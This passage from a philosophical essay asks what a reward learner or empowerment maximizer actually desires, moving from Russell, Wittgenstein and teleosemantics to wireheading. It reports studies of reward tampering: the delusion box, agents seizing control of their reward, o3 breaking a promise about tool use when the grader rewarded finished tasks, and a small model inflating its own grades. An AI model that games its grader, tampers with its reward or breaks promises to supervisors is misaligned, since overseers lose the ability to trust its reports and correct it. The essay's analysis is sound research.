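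Russell defined desire in terms of a "behaviour-cycle", a series of movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result occurs, unless death, an accident or another cycle interrupts it. The result that ends the cycle, normally with a period of quiet, is its "purpose", and the animal desires that purpose as long as the cycle lasts. A hungry dog wanders about, sniffs, finds food, eats it and lies down. By this definition, the dog desired food because food ended its restlessness.

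On this theory a desire pushes a creature to act, whether or not it foresees the goal. A bird building its first nest can't foresee the chicks, so it must have a separate impulse to perform each step. In people the push is some discomfort, such as hunger, and they learn only from experience what will stop it. They can therefore be mistaken about what they want, especially when they have never had it.

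Russell saw that the pattern also occurs where nobody would speak of desire. A river keeps moving until it reaches the sea or a hollow it can't flow out of. An animal that falls off a cliff struggles on the way down and lies still at the bottom. He did not count the fall as desire because it is obviously mechanical, and because animals that survive a fall tend not to repeat it.

### Wittgenstein's punch

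Ludwig Wittgenstein objected to the view that the object of a desire is whatever ends it. On that view, he said, if he wanted to eat an apple and someone punched him in the stomach so that he lost his appetite, the punch was what he had wanted all along. He also noted that people sometimes say they wished for an apple but a pear satisfied them. If the view were right, this remark would make no sense, because the pear would have been what they wished for.

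*Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire* (Griffin, 2015) shows that Russell himself had used much the same argument in 1913 against the philosopher William James, who explained knowledge of a thing by the way an idea leads a person to it. Russell imagined setting off to look for his dog in the next street, falling into a coal-cellar, and finding that the dog had fallen in too. His idea led him to the dog, but he hadn't known where it was. Griffin then changes the example so that the dog isn't in the cellar. The fall still ends the search, so Russell's later theory implies that he was looking for the fall.

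Russell could reply that his definition concerns what a cycle *tends* to cause, and looking for apples seldom leads to a punch. Griffin answers that this is circular. To find out how apple-seeking usually ends, we must first know which episodes are apple-seeking, and Russell can identify them only by how they end. The reply also gives the wrong result when attempts usually fail. By this standard, a police force that rarely catches anyone would want criminals to escape. People have also wanted the elixir of life, though none of their many attempts to find it had any tendency to produce it.

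Appealing to accidents doesn't help either. When a bottle slips from someone's hand, an observer can call it an accident only by assuming that the person didn't want to drop it. Griffin's clearest case is someone who goes to the fruit bowl for a banana, finds none left and eats an apple. Their movements are the same as those of someone who went for an apple, so an observer can't tell from the behaviour or its outcome that they wanted a banana.

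Baumann thinks that part of Russell's theory can be repaired by requiring that the relief be pleasant and that it result from behaviour that the discomfort set off. This excludes the punch, and also a drug that someone else slips into one's coffee. But it doesn't exclude the pear, which relieved the discomfort in the required way. Baumann concludes that Wittgenstein was right about the objects of desire. He keeps Russell's smaller point that rational people expect what they want to satisfy them. It would be very odd for someone to say that they wanted an apple but that it wouldn't satisfy them in any way.

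### Why reward doesn't settle it

Russell's theory and reinforcement learning both draw on the work of Edward Thorndike, a psychologist who studied how animals learn. *Russell and Behaviorism* (2022) traces Russell's definitions of pleasure and discomfort to Thorndike. Thorndike's "law of effect" of 1911 described how reward and punishment change an animal's tendency to choose an action, and *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) names it as a starting point of reinforcement learning. Someone might therefore treat a reward learner as Russell treated the dog, and say that it wants whatever calms it down or rewards it.

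The punch is a counterexample to the first suggestion, because what ends a behaviour need not be what was desired. A reward learner's behaviour settles once its predictions match the rewards it gets. It also settles if an engineer turns off learning, or if a sensor jams and every reading comes out the same, but we wouldn't say the learner had been seeking either of those.

The pear example shows what is wrong with the second. Suppose a fault in the critic makes it give a high reward in one dead end. The learner will start going there more often. The fault has reinforced the behaviour, but this doesn't show that the learner wanted the dead end, or the fault, before it came across them. It may have wanted open positions and been rewarded for something else.

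The reward theory of desire avoids the crudest version of this mistake because it makes a desire's object depend on which representations drive learning, not on which events trigger learning. But it must still explain what those representations represent.

Crane (2013), in *Wittgenstein and Intentionality*, reports Wittgenstein's view that a wish for a certain event is the wish that the event would fulfil, and that this is a rule for using the word "wish", not a discovery about a link between minds and the world. In *Wittgenstein on intentionality and mental representation*, Crane argues that such remarks don't solve the problem of how mental states can be about things. Under this rule, an apple fulfils a wish for an apple, but the rule doesn't explain what makes some state of a brain or a program a wish for an apple in the first place.

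### Fly, food or moving dot?

Philosophers who look for that further fact often start with the example of a frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond strongly to small dark things moving across its field of view. The frog snaps at these things, which in a pond are usually flies, but it will also snap at a small pellet rolled past it.

The cells' activity might represent a fly, food, or merely a small dark moving thing. In the pond these nearly always occur together, so the frog's ordinary behaviour fits all three descriptions. Whether a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake depends on which description is right. If the cells represent food, they misrepresented the pellet, but if they represent small dark moving things, they were correct and the frog was just unlucky. The same question arises for the desire behind the snap, which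 could be for a fly, for food, or for a moving dot in the mouth.

The main answers appeal to function. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, set out Ruth Millikan's version, in which a sender produces a representation and a receiver acts on it. The sender and receiver both have functions of the kind described earlier, called "proper functions", which can come from deliberate design as well as from natural selection or learning.

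For Millikan, what a signal represents depends on what its receiver needed. The frog's snapping and digestion helped its ancestors survive only when the thing they caught was food, so the cells' activity represents food. Karen Neander looks instead at the sender, the frog's visual system, which has the job of responding to the features it is sensitive to: small size, darkness and movement. On her view, the frog that snaps at a pellet sees it correctly.

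Jerry Fodor doubted that natural selection could decide between such descriptions. If every small dark moving thing in the ancestral pond was a fly, then a frog that aimed at flies and a frog that aimed at moving dots would have eaten the same meals and left the same number of offspring. Millikan can reply that an explanation of the frog's survival must mention nourishment, and Neander that an explanation of how its eye works must mention movement. Each is right about something, which suggests that the frog's response has two functions, and which one we choose may depend on what we are trying to explain.

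The function-based theory has another ambiguity when applied to desires, because each result of a desire leads to another. Hunger makes an animal eat, eating keeps it alive, and staying alive allows it to have young. If the object of a desire were the last result in its series, every desire would be for offspring. A common remedy is to pick the result specific to that desire. Hunger and thirst both help an animal survive, but only hunger does so by getting it food.

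If deliberate design can confer functions, as Pain and Mann hold, then the planner's score can have one. What the planner desires would then depend on what its engineers built the score to achieve. They might have wanted the robot to have real influence over its surroundings, or to see whether a calculation could balance a pole.

### The distant cause and the nearer ones

Light reflected from a fly forms an image in a frog's eye, the image excites the first layer of nerve cells, and these excite the cells that respond to small dark moving things. Philosophers use the term "distality problem" for the question of why the activity of these last cells should represent the fly, and not the image or the first nerve cells. In one respect the nearer causes are better candidates, because they predict the activity more reliably than the fly does, since a pellet that casts the same image has the same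 effect.

Desires involve a similar chain, from what a creature gets to the learning that follows. When a thirsty rat drinks, the water wets its mouth, fills its stomach, dilutes its blood and sets off activity in its reward system. The rat might want the water, the wet mouth, the diluted blood or the activity. In normal drinking it gets all of them before its behaviour changes.

Millikan and Neander extend their answers to this case. For Millikan, the image on the retina can't be what the receiver needed, because the image never provided the frog with food. For Neander, the state represents the thing in front of the frog, because the frog's visual system responds to the image as a means of responding to that thing, and not the reverse.

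Fred Dretske's account relies on learning. He held that an animal's inner state can come to cause movement because of what it indicates. Suppose a rat finds that pressing a lever when a tone sounds brings food. An inner state that indicates the tone then comes to control the pressing because it indicates the tone, and so acquires the function of indicating it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske held that desires determine which states of affairs will drive this kind of learning. On this view, a rat wants food if getting food reinforces the behavior that came before it.

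Learning also helped him explain why an inner state represents a distant thing rather than the nearby signals of it. A rat can learn that a tone means food, and later that a light, a smell or a click does. There is no fixed limit to the signals it could learn, and all they have in common is their connection to food. So if the rat's inner state represents anything constant, it represents food.

A similar argument from perception doesn't depend on learning. As a door swings open, its image on the retina changes from a rectangle to a narrow trapezium, but the person watching still sees a rectangular door. Psychologists call this constancy. The inner state tracks one distant thing through many different nearby signals, and a description that mentions only the signals misses what they have in common. Tyler Burge treats constancy as a mark of true perception, and Peter Schulte offers it as a solution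 to the distality problem. A critic can still say that the state represents a long list of alternative signals, but would have to refer to the door to determine which signals belong on the list.

Some creatures have only one signal for finding what they need. Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field and lead them down, away from surface water whose oxygen is poisonous to them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. Dretske saw nothing that settled whether the magnets' job is to point to safe water or only along the magnetic field.

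### Errors about estimates

Nicholas Shea applied this kind of reasoning to the signals that drive learning. A learner uses the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, to correct its stored estimate of how much reward an option will bring. Shea argued in 2012 that this signal represents something about another representation.

His argument depends on how the system uses the signal. A positive error makes the system raise the stored estimate, and this correction works only if the estimate was too low. So the signal must correctly represent how the content of the estimate compares with the reward. It also serves as an instruction to raise the estimate by a corresponding amount.

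Suppose a learner expects a reward of 1 bit for going through an opening, and finds an open cell with an estimated empowerment of 2.32 bits. Ignoring later rewards, the prediction error is 2.32 − 1 = 1.32 bits. That number contains nothing about cells, walls or options. The learner would have received the same 1.32 if it had expected 2 bits and got 3.32, or if the whole difference had come from a fault in the critic.

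If Shea is right, a learner's error signal is about an estimate, so we can't identify what the learner desires from what the signal is about. But the learner's desires need not be about its own estimates. When an editor writes "too long" beside a paragraph on horses, the note is about the paragraph, but the paragraph is still about horses. What the learner desires must depend on what its reward and estimates represent.

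Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, denies that prediction errors are representations. She regards them as evaluations, which a system uses to adjust itself and which have their own standard of success. Pain and Mann hold that errors in predicting sensory input represent the discrepancy between a prediction and the state of affairs it predicts. On their view, one side of the comparison lies outside the system. Neither view explains what a desire is about, since an error can only show that something differed from what the system expected.

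### The chain inside an empowerment maximizer

An empowerment maximizer has its own series of causes. It runs from the world's response to the agent's actions, through the sensor readings and the world model, to the estimate and, in a reward learner, the reward signal. A desire could have any of these for its object:

| Possible object | What would fulfil the desire |
|---|---|
| Control over the world | The agent's actions could make a large difference to its surroundings |
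| Control over its sensors | The agent's actions could make a large difference to its later readings |
| A high estimate | The agent's calculation gives a high number |
| The reward signal | The learning system receives a high number |

When the sensors are good and the model is accurate, the conditions mostly hold at the same time. If the agent in the open cell is a reward learner, it has all four, so its ordinary behaviour doesn't show which one it wants.

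Rusanen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the agent's desire could be about any of the distant candidates. They argue that when a reinforcement learner plans with a model, the model represents states of a "synthetic environment", the set of states that its programmers specified, and not real objects such as a hand or a leaf. The synthetic environment must correspond well enough to the real one for the system to work, but feedback from the real world may only cause changes in the system, and causing a change in the system isn't enough to be represented by it. If they are right, an agent that plans only over its own model has no state that is about control over the world.

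Function and constancy suggest that the answer depends on the agent. Klyubin and colleagues' maze agent senses its position directly, with one reading for each cell. Nothing in it distinguishes being in a cell from having the matching reading, much as the bacterium can't tell safe water from the pull of a magnet. A self-driving car that combines cameras, radar and laser sensors can keep tracking the same pedestrian when glare blinds the cameras. A planner built on such a system would more plausibly represent options in the world, because its states would track the same doorway or obstacle through very different readings.

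### Separating the candidates

A person who wants a banana can't show it by choosing from a bowl that contains only apples. If the bowl contains both fruits, the person will take the banana. This suggests a general method, called a separation test, for finding out which of two things an agent wants. The tester arranges a situation in which the agent can get one without the other, makes sure that the agent represents both, and sees which one it pursues.

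Such tests are quite easy to apply to people. Suppose a father whose daughter is lost at sea can either send a lifeboat or take a pill that will make him certain she is safe. He understands that the pill won't help her. If he sends the boat, he wanted her to be safe, and believing that she was would not have been enough.

An agent's choice shows what it wants only if the agent understands its options. Suppose that someone paints four doors on the walls of a sealed room, and that a planner's model represents them as real. The planner will prefer this room to one with a single real door. A person who wanted a way out and was fooled by the paint would choose the same room, so the planner's choice doesn't show that it cares only about its estimate. Because both are mistaken about the world, their choices don't reveal whether either would choose control or a high estimate of it if they knew the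 difference.

A fairer test needs an agent whose model includes its own calculations. Suppose a dead end in the maze has a true empowerment of 1 bit but contains a device that adds 3 bits to any estimate the agent makes there. The open cell has a true empowerment of 2.32 bits and no device. The agent's model correctly predicts the true empowerment of each place and the estimate it would make there, which is 4 bits in the dead end and 2.32 bits in the open cell. Going to the dead end would be evidence that the agent wants a high estimate, and going to the open cell would be evidence that it wants empowerment itself.

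Because the test depends on what the agent represents, it can be applied to goals that nobody has ever achieved. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx imagines Kurt, who optimizes for holiness, and notes that this can explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing in the world is holy. Kurt can still be offered a choice between a pilgrimage he believes is holy and a pleasant holiday he believes isn't. The alchemist who never finds the elixir of life can likewise choose between two flasks with different labels.

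The test can mislead when an agent wants one thing only as a means to another. *The Evaluative Mind* (Haas, 2023) gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which has a high expected value because it leads to coffee but need not be rewarding itself. Similarly, an agent might go to the device because it expects a high estimate to bring it something else, such as a longer run before its operators switch it off. Removing that further benefit would show whether the agent still goes without it.

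Testing a learning agent can also change what it desires. If a reward learner receives 4 bits of reward in the alley, it will probably come back, and by then it may have a desire that it lacked before. Russell noticed something similar in people, who often come to want something because they believe they want it. The agent's first choice is therefore the most informative one, and it must come from a prediction. A learner without a world model cannot make that prediction, because it learns about the device only by receiving the reward.

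The most serious limit is that some agents can't represent the difference. A frog surrounded by motionless flies will starve. This case separates flies from movement, but the frog hasn't rejected the flies, because it can't see a still fly as food. One could reasonably conclude that its desire has no object as precise as "fly" or "moving dot", and that no further experiment would find one. Millikan would disagree, because she thinks the frog's history gives its states a definite content even if the frog can't make the distinction. The same disagreement would arise over a planner whose model doesn't represent its own estimate of its control. Someone who relies on the agent's choices would say its desire isn't specifically for control or for a high estimate, while someone who relies on function would look at why its engineers built it.

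## Does it want the reward signal?

People who think that artificial agents want reward often argue that engineers train the agent to maximize reward, and that an agent wants whatever its training makes it maximize. This argument doesn't apply to the planner, which has no reward signal, or to an as-if agent. For the reward learner, it depends on both the claim about training and the claim about wanting.

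### What training does

One simple learning rule shows what training on reward involves. After each action, it changes the policy's settings as follows:

change = learning rate × (reward − average reward) × (direction that makes the last action more likely)

Suppose a learner is in the blind alley, and the way out leads to an open cell. It picks each of its five actions equally often, and its reward is the estimated empowerment of the cell where it ends up. Its average reward is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.26 bits. Leaving gives it 1.06 bits more than average, so the rule makes leaving more likely, while walking into a wall gives it 0.26 bits less, so the rule makes that less likely. After enough repetitions it almost always leaves.

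Here the update rule uses the reward only as a multiplier, after the agent has acted, and the policy never receives it as an input. Training pushes the policy towards higher reward, but the agent may contain nothing that represents reward.

The push also depends on what the learner has tried. Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximizing policy typically assume that the learner tries every action in every state repeatedly. In a 2022 essay criticizing the argument, AI researcher Alex Turner pointed out that a real-world agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. A drug on the other side of the world doesn't attract people who have never taken it, however rewarding it would be. Similarly, a learner that has never entered one wing of a maze may have no tendency to go there, even if the highest reward is there.

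### From training to wanting

The claim about wanting has clear counterexamples. Turner cites evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main aim in life. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from machine learning, in which researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin at the far right of each level. The agent learned to run right whether or not the coin was there, so it was pursuing neither the coin nor the reward.

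Turner explains such cases by noting that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that reliably comes with it. In the maze, high reward comes with open cells, few walls and varied sensor readings. An agent that wanted the signal and an agent that wanted open cells would go to the same places and collect the same reward, so training would not favour either.

The argument therefore fails as a proof. Some learners might still want reward, and whether a particular one does depends on how it makes decisions.

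### The delusion box

Some agents pursue reward by definition. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) examines what such agents would do if they could control their own inputs. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

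Between the world and the agent's sensors, Ring and Orseau placed a "delusion box", a program that changes each observation before the agent receives it. At first it passes everything through unchanged. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, one that affects the world and one that can reprogram the box. They then compared four agents that differ mainly in what they count as success:

| Agent | What it counts as success | What it does with the box |
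|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward in each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal | Produces those observations, if that is quicker than reaching the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Makes its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

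The reinforcement-learning agent has to be confident enough that the box exists before it will use it. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let r be the reward it expects per step without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box to set the reward to 1 is worth at least P. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), since the reward could be as high as 1 if there is no box. The first value is higher when P > 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 without using the box will therefore use it by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

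The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence. It can reach its goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of doing so. If it can fake the right observations in three steps but needs eight to reach the goal, it will use the box once P exceeds 2³⁻⁸, or 1/32. The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box in the long run, because it can't learn anything about the world behind the box from output it programmed itself.

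Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code. The reinforcement-learning agent can guarantee itself full reward while its code stays intact, so in the case they analyse, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. It can fake the reward and still receive accurate information, so it doesn't have to blind itself as the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do.

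These results are presented as arguments, not full proofs. They show what an agent that wants reward would do, but not that training produces such an agent, because the reinforcement-learning agent is already defined as choosing actions by the reward it expects to receive.

### Scoring outcomes instead of rewards

Daniel Dewey, also writing in 2011, contrasted agents of this kind with agents that have a utility function, a rule that gives each possible course of events a score. Both consider the futures h that might follow an action a, and weight each by its probability:

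reward maximizer: Σₕ P(h | a) × (total reward received in h)

utility maximizer: Σₕ P(h | a) × U(h)

The reward maximizer values a future by the reward it would receive there, while the utility maximizer uses its current function U, whatever reward it would receive.

Suppose we vary the maze so that an amplifier in one dead end adds 3 bits to the reward on its way from the critic to the learning rule. The agent's actual empowerment there is 1 bit, and its critic estimates this correctly, but the learning rule receives 4 bits. In the open cell, the actual empowerment, the critic's estimate and the reward received are all 2.32 bits. If both agents know all this, the reward maximizer goes to the amplifier, while an agent whose utility function scores empowerment goes to the open cell.

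A utility function doesn't protect an agent from every kind of fake, because what the agent pursues depends on what the function scores. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a utility function and still uses the delusion box, because the function takes only observations as input.

Dewey also proposed a "value learner", which doesn't know its utility function in advance and learns about it from evidence. It weights each candidate function by how probable the evidence makes it:

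value learner: Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

Its designers could supply reward as part of that evidence. The agent would then have to work out what the reward was evidence of.

### Can an agent tell the message from its meaning?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that when people send an agent a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent can never be sure what they like. It might conclude that they like the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. The agent would then have a reason to take control of its own reward.

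The amplifier shows why the evidence is one-sided. Suppose an agent is considering two hypotheses about its goal. Under the first, its goal is to have options, and the reward measures how many it has. Under the second, its goal is the reward itself. The two hypotheses agree everywhere in the maze except at the amplifier. If the agent goes there and receives 4 bits in a dead end, the reward doesn't match its options, which is evidence against the first hypothesis. The same reward can't be evidence against the second, under which any reward the agent receives counts toward the goal.

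The agent could keep the first hypothesis by blaming the amplifier for what it observed. The visit then favours neither hypothesis, so the agent's choice depends on how probable it thought each one was beforehand. If it gives probability p to the reward hypothesis, the amplifier is worth 4p + 1 × (1 − p) bits to it, and the open cell is worth 2.32 bits on either hypothesis. It will go to the amplifier only if p is above 0.44.

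Turner's essay takes a different view of learning, in which reward strengthens the thoughts and habits that led to an action. When someone goes out for pizza with friends, the reward of eating strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was already having them. Turner then imagines an AI that people have rewarded, by pressing a button, for putting rubbish in a bin. If the AI learns what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would make it care more about pressing buttons and less about rubbish, which is a bad outcome by its present standards.

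The two positions are about different agents. Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that plans in an unknown environment and treats its goal as something to infer. Turner was discussing policy-gradient methods without a world model, like the learning rule above, in which reward changes the agent's habits and the agent need not draw any conclusions from it. He accepts that AIXI would maximize its reward but doubts that AIXI is a good guide to trained systems. People disagree about how many real algorithms resemble AIXI in this respect. According to the online forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argues that a broad range of them do treat reward as the target.

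Another disagreement is about whether the agent would try tampering before it could predict the results. If it pressed the button by accident early in training, the reward would strengthen button-pressing. Turner suggests keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

Planning ahead doesn't by itself make an agent want reward. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes describes a learner with a world model as an agent with desires plus a "little demon" that edits them, using the reward signal to raise or lower the desirability of whatever the agent is thinking about. The desires are therefore about things in the world model, such as food or friends. The reward signal can become one of those things if the agent has a concept of it.

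Byrnes gives reasons why the desire for the reward signal might be weak. The learning rule may give most of the credit to things that happen just before an unexpected reward, and the reward itself comes too late to get much. Earlier desires also have an advantage, which he calls "finders keepers". A child learns that sweets predict reward. Years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward, but by then she already expects it, so the learning rule doesn't make the brain signals desirable. The same would apply to a maze learner that already expects high reward in open cells and then discovers that its critic produces a number there.

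He therefore distinguishes a weak drive, wanting more reward if all else is equal, from a strong drive, wanting only reward. He expects the weak drive to be the more likely problem, as it is in people.

### Evidence from language models

Large language models have changed one of Turner's premises. They learn the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that already occur. Turner acknowledged this in 2025 and said he thought reward optimization was more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously.

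Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for something close to a desire for the reward signal in the reinforcement-learning run that produced OpenAI's o3 model. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards the behaviour developers intend, a model that wants to please the grader will act the same as one that wants to do what its developers intend. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs to tell the two apart.

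The researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. Another copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how the two copies wrote code showed whose preference had more influence. The researchers did this with three features of coding style, with every pairing of the grader, the users, the leadership and European law, and at four stages of training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew as training went on, while the balance among the other three changed comparatively little.

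The effect was larger when honesty conflicted with success. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. Late in training, the model broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. Earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

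These models meet a condition that the coin-collecting agent fails, because their behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader. Anthropic found related evidence inside its model Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues report that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

This does not yet show that a model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval as an end from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. They studied one training run, before any safety training, mostly on short programming tasks. Their test also concerns what the grader approves of, which a model could care about without caring about the number that reaches the learning rule.

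OpenAI researchers reported in March 2026 that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how they were being graded as this kind of training continued. A sceptical post, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, quotes the researchers' concession that such reasoning may be hard to classify as "terminal rather than instrumental", which is the same gap in the evidence. Turner has proposed a stricter standard, which the o3 results don't meet. Given a clear choice, the system must choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks. It must also try to influence the signal itself, and ordinary training must be the cause.

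A simpler experiment does involve the signal itself. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026), two small language models performed a task and then graded their own answers. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in another an outside measure set the reward. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for writing summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward, its accuracy was about 0.20.

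The result matters for empowerment learners, whose critics also produce their own rewards. But it doesn't show that the language models wanted high grades. The learning rule, like the one above, strengthens whatever came before a high reward. If giving a high grade brings a high reward, the rule will produce more high grades even in a model that doesn't understand what the grades are for. Some inflation also occurred without this incentive. Grades exceeded accuracy on the summaries by about 0.55 when they had no effect on reward, compared with about 0.92 when they set the reward.

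### What the reward theory implies

The reward theory of desire defines desire by its connection to reward, but it distinguishes what a creature represents as a reward from the learning signal that this representation triggers. If a dancer represents his partner's smile as a reward, he wants the smile. The learning signal makes this representation a desire, but it isn't what he wants.

The dancer would want the signal itself only if he also represented it and that representation helped drive further learning. He might read about dopamine, start thinking of his own dopamine as something to increase, and find those thoughts rewarding. Few people come to want dopamine this way, and even fewer want it instead of smiles.

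In Mohamed and Rezende's learner, the same number is both the empowerment estimate and the reward. According to the reward theory, what the learner desires depends on what that number represents. The number's effect on the policy explains only why the learner has a desire at all.

### Reward as evidence

de Font-Reaulx draws a similar line in his theory of motivation, which he calls evidentialism. He begins with a puzzle. Reward is supposed to be a simple signal that updates an animal's expectations, and it is also supposed to be what the animal is ultimately trying to get. Nothing in people seems to fit both descriptions.

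One proposal is that reward is the signal that food, sex or injury sets off from birth. This explains learning well, but it makes love and science mere means to more of that signal, and implies that the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced it. A rival proposal is that reward is the achievement of one's goals. Juechems and Summerfield develop a version of this in *Where does value come from?*, in which an animal's reward is how much closer it gets to a desired state, such as being well hydrated. De Font-Reaulx objects that people learn many of their goals, and learning already needs a target.

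He argues that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that the mind tries to maximize this quantity rather than the signals. He compares this to vision. An object causes a signal in the retina, which the visual system uses to judge how far away the object is, but the judgement is about the object. In the same way, a stimulus causes a reward signal, which the mind uses to judge how valuable the stimulus is.

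This theory explains why a rational agent wouldn't wirehead, that is, raise the signal directly instead of bringing about what the signal is meant to track. Reward from a button is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and an agent that knows where the reward comes from can discount it. In the amplifier case, the agent would expect 4 bits in the dead end whether or not the place had any value, so receiving them would be no evidence that it did.

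The comparison with seeing is weakest where signals mislead. A person who doubts an apparent distance can check it by walking or with a tape measure. De Font-Reaulx's example of failure is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar, so its estimates never converge on the truth. But if its signals only ever respond to sugar, the agent will end up behaving exactly like one whose basic value was sugar from the start, and it is unclear what makes healthy eating its real target.

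He defines basic value as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, but in both agents motivation follows sugar. He could reply that people have several signals that check one another, as when a stomach ache follows too many sweets, and that they can revise a value by reasoning. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. But that works only if the person already cares about calories, and on this theory he would still have to explain where the evidence for caring comes from.

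*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* also treats reward signals as evidence of a person's values, but it compares those values to a fictional character, who has few features beyond what the story supplies. If values are like that, there may be no further fact about them for a reward signal to misrepresent, and the case for ignoring the button is weaker.

Whether evidentialism applies to an artificial learner depends largely on how it is programmed. In the standard algorithm, as de Font-Reaulx notes, the agent learns from the same number it tries to maximize. An engineer could instead write a learner that treated each reward as a noisy measurement of its true empowerment and tried to maximize that empowerment. Such a learner would avoid the amplifier if it knew about it.

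### Which empowerment maximizers could want reward

The planner has no reward signal to want. The evolved as-if agents have none either, since the scores that shaped them existed only in the selection program.

A reward learner whose policy turns sensor readings directly into actions can't want the signal if nothing in it represents the signal. It may keep returning to the amplifier after finding it by accident, but only because the reward strengthened the steps that led there. Such learners usually begin without any knowledge of language or how training works, so Turner's original argument applies to them more fully than to language models.

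A reward learner that wanted the signal would need a world model that included the signal, and would have to choose its actions by the signal it predicted. Two learners could both know about the amplifier before visiting it and still choose differently. One predicts the cell that each move leads to and scores it with its present critic, so it compares 1 bit for the amplifier with 2.32 for the open cell and goes to the open cell. The other predicts the number that would reach its learning rule, so it compares 4 bits with 2.32 and goes to the amplifier. In a maze without an amplifier, the two could behave identically and have identical training records.

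Many real learners with world models fall between these two, because they plan with a learned prediction of reward. Before visiting the amplifier, such a learner may predict 1 bit there, as in any other dead end, and stay away. After a visit it may predict 4 and return, either because it mistakenly believes the dead end is a good place or because it wants the signal. Showing it that the extra 3 bits come from the amplifier would help separate these explanations, provided it could use that information to revise its prediction. If it understood this and still went back, with nothing else to gain there, the best explanation would be that it wanted the signal. It would then have little use for open cells, except where they helped it keep the amplifier running.

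## Does it want a high estimate from its own model?

Salge and colleagues point out that an agent makes decisions using "the agent's approximation of its own empowerment", which a poor world model will skew. Its actual empowerment depends on its body and the world around it. A planner that always moves to the state with the highest calculated empowerment is therefore choosing by an estimate, so someone might conclude that it wants a high estimate.

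The estimate is the agent's subjective empowerment, and the actual value is its objective empowerment. The two can differ because the agent is in error, as when it takes a locked door to be open. They can also differ because it is ignorant without believing anything false, as when it knows that one of two doors is locked but not which. The literature uses the same pair of terms for both cases. Wilson and colleagues use them for error, since the agent's beliefs about what its actions do may be false. Klyubin and colleagues, in their 2008 paper, use them for ignorance, with objective empowerment requiring access to the full state of the world and subjective empowerment using only the agent's sensor history.

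### Acting on an estimate

A woman who wants her friend to be happy has to rely on her own beliefs when she buys a present. She picks the one she believes the friend will like best, so in a sense she always picks the highest estimate of her friend's happiness. It doesn't follow that she wants to have the belief. If she did, she would be just as willing to let someone fool her into thinking her friend liked the present.

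The computer scientist Bill Hibbard makes the same point about his dogs in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). The dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and so judges them reasonably happy. His judgement comes from a mental model, but because he cares about the dogs, he will avoid delusions that would distort his picture of how they are.

The pole-balancing planner described earlier uses its score in the same way. The score ranks the states that the planner predicts, but it isn't a feature of any of those states. The planner's model doesn't represent its own calculation, so the planner can't aim at a high score as such. An agent can therefore use an estimate without wanting it to be high, though an agent whose model included its own calculations might be able to want that.

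### Eight buttons

Suppose such an agent is in a room with eight buttons. Four turn a lamp on and the other four turn it off, so its empowerment there is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and the agent knows this. The agent can also use a terminal in the room to edit its world model so that the model treats every button as having a different effect. It would then calculate its empowerment as log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Another room down the corridor has four buttons that really do four different things, so the agent's empowerment there would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The agent has time to make the edit or walk to the other room, but not both.

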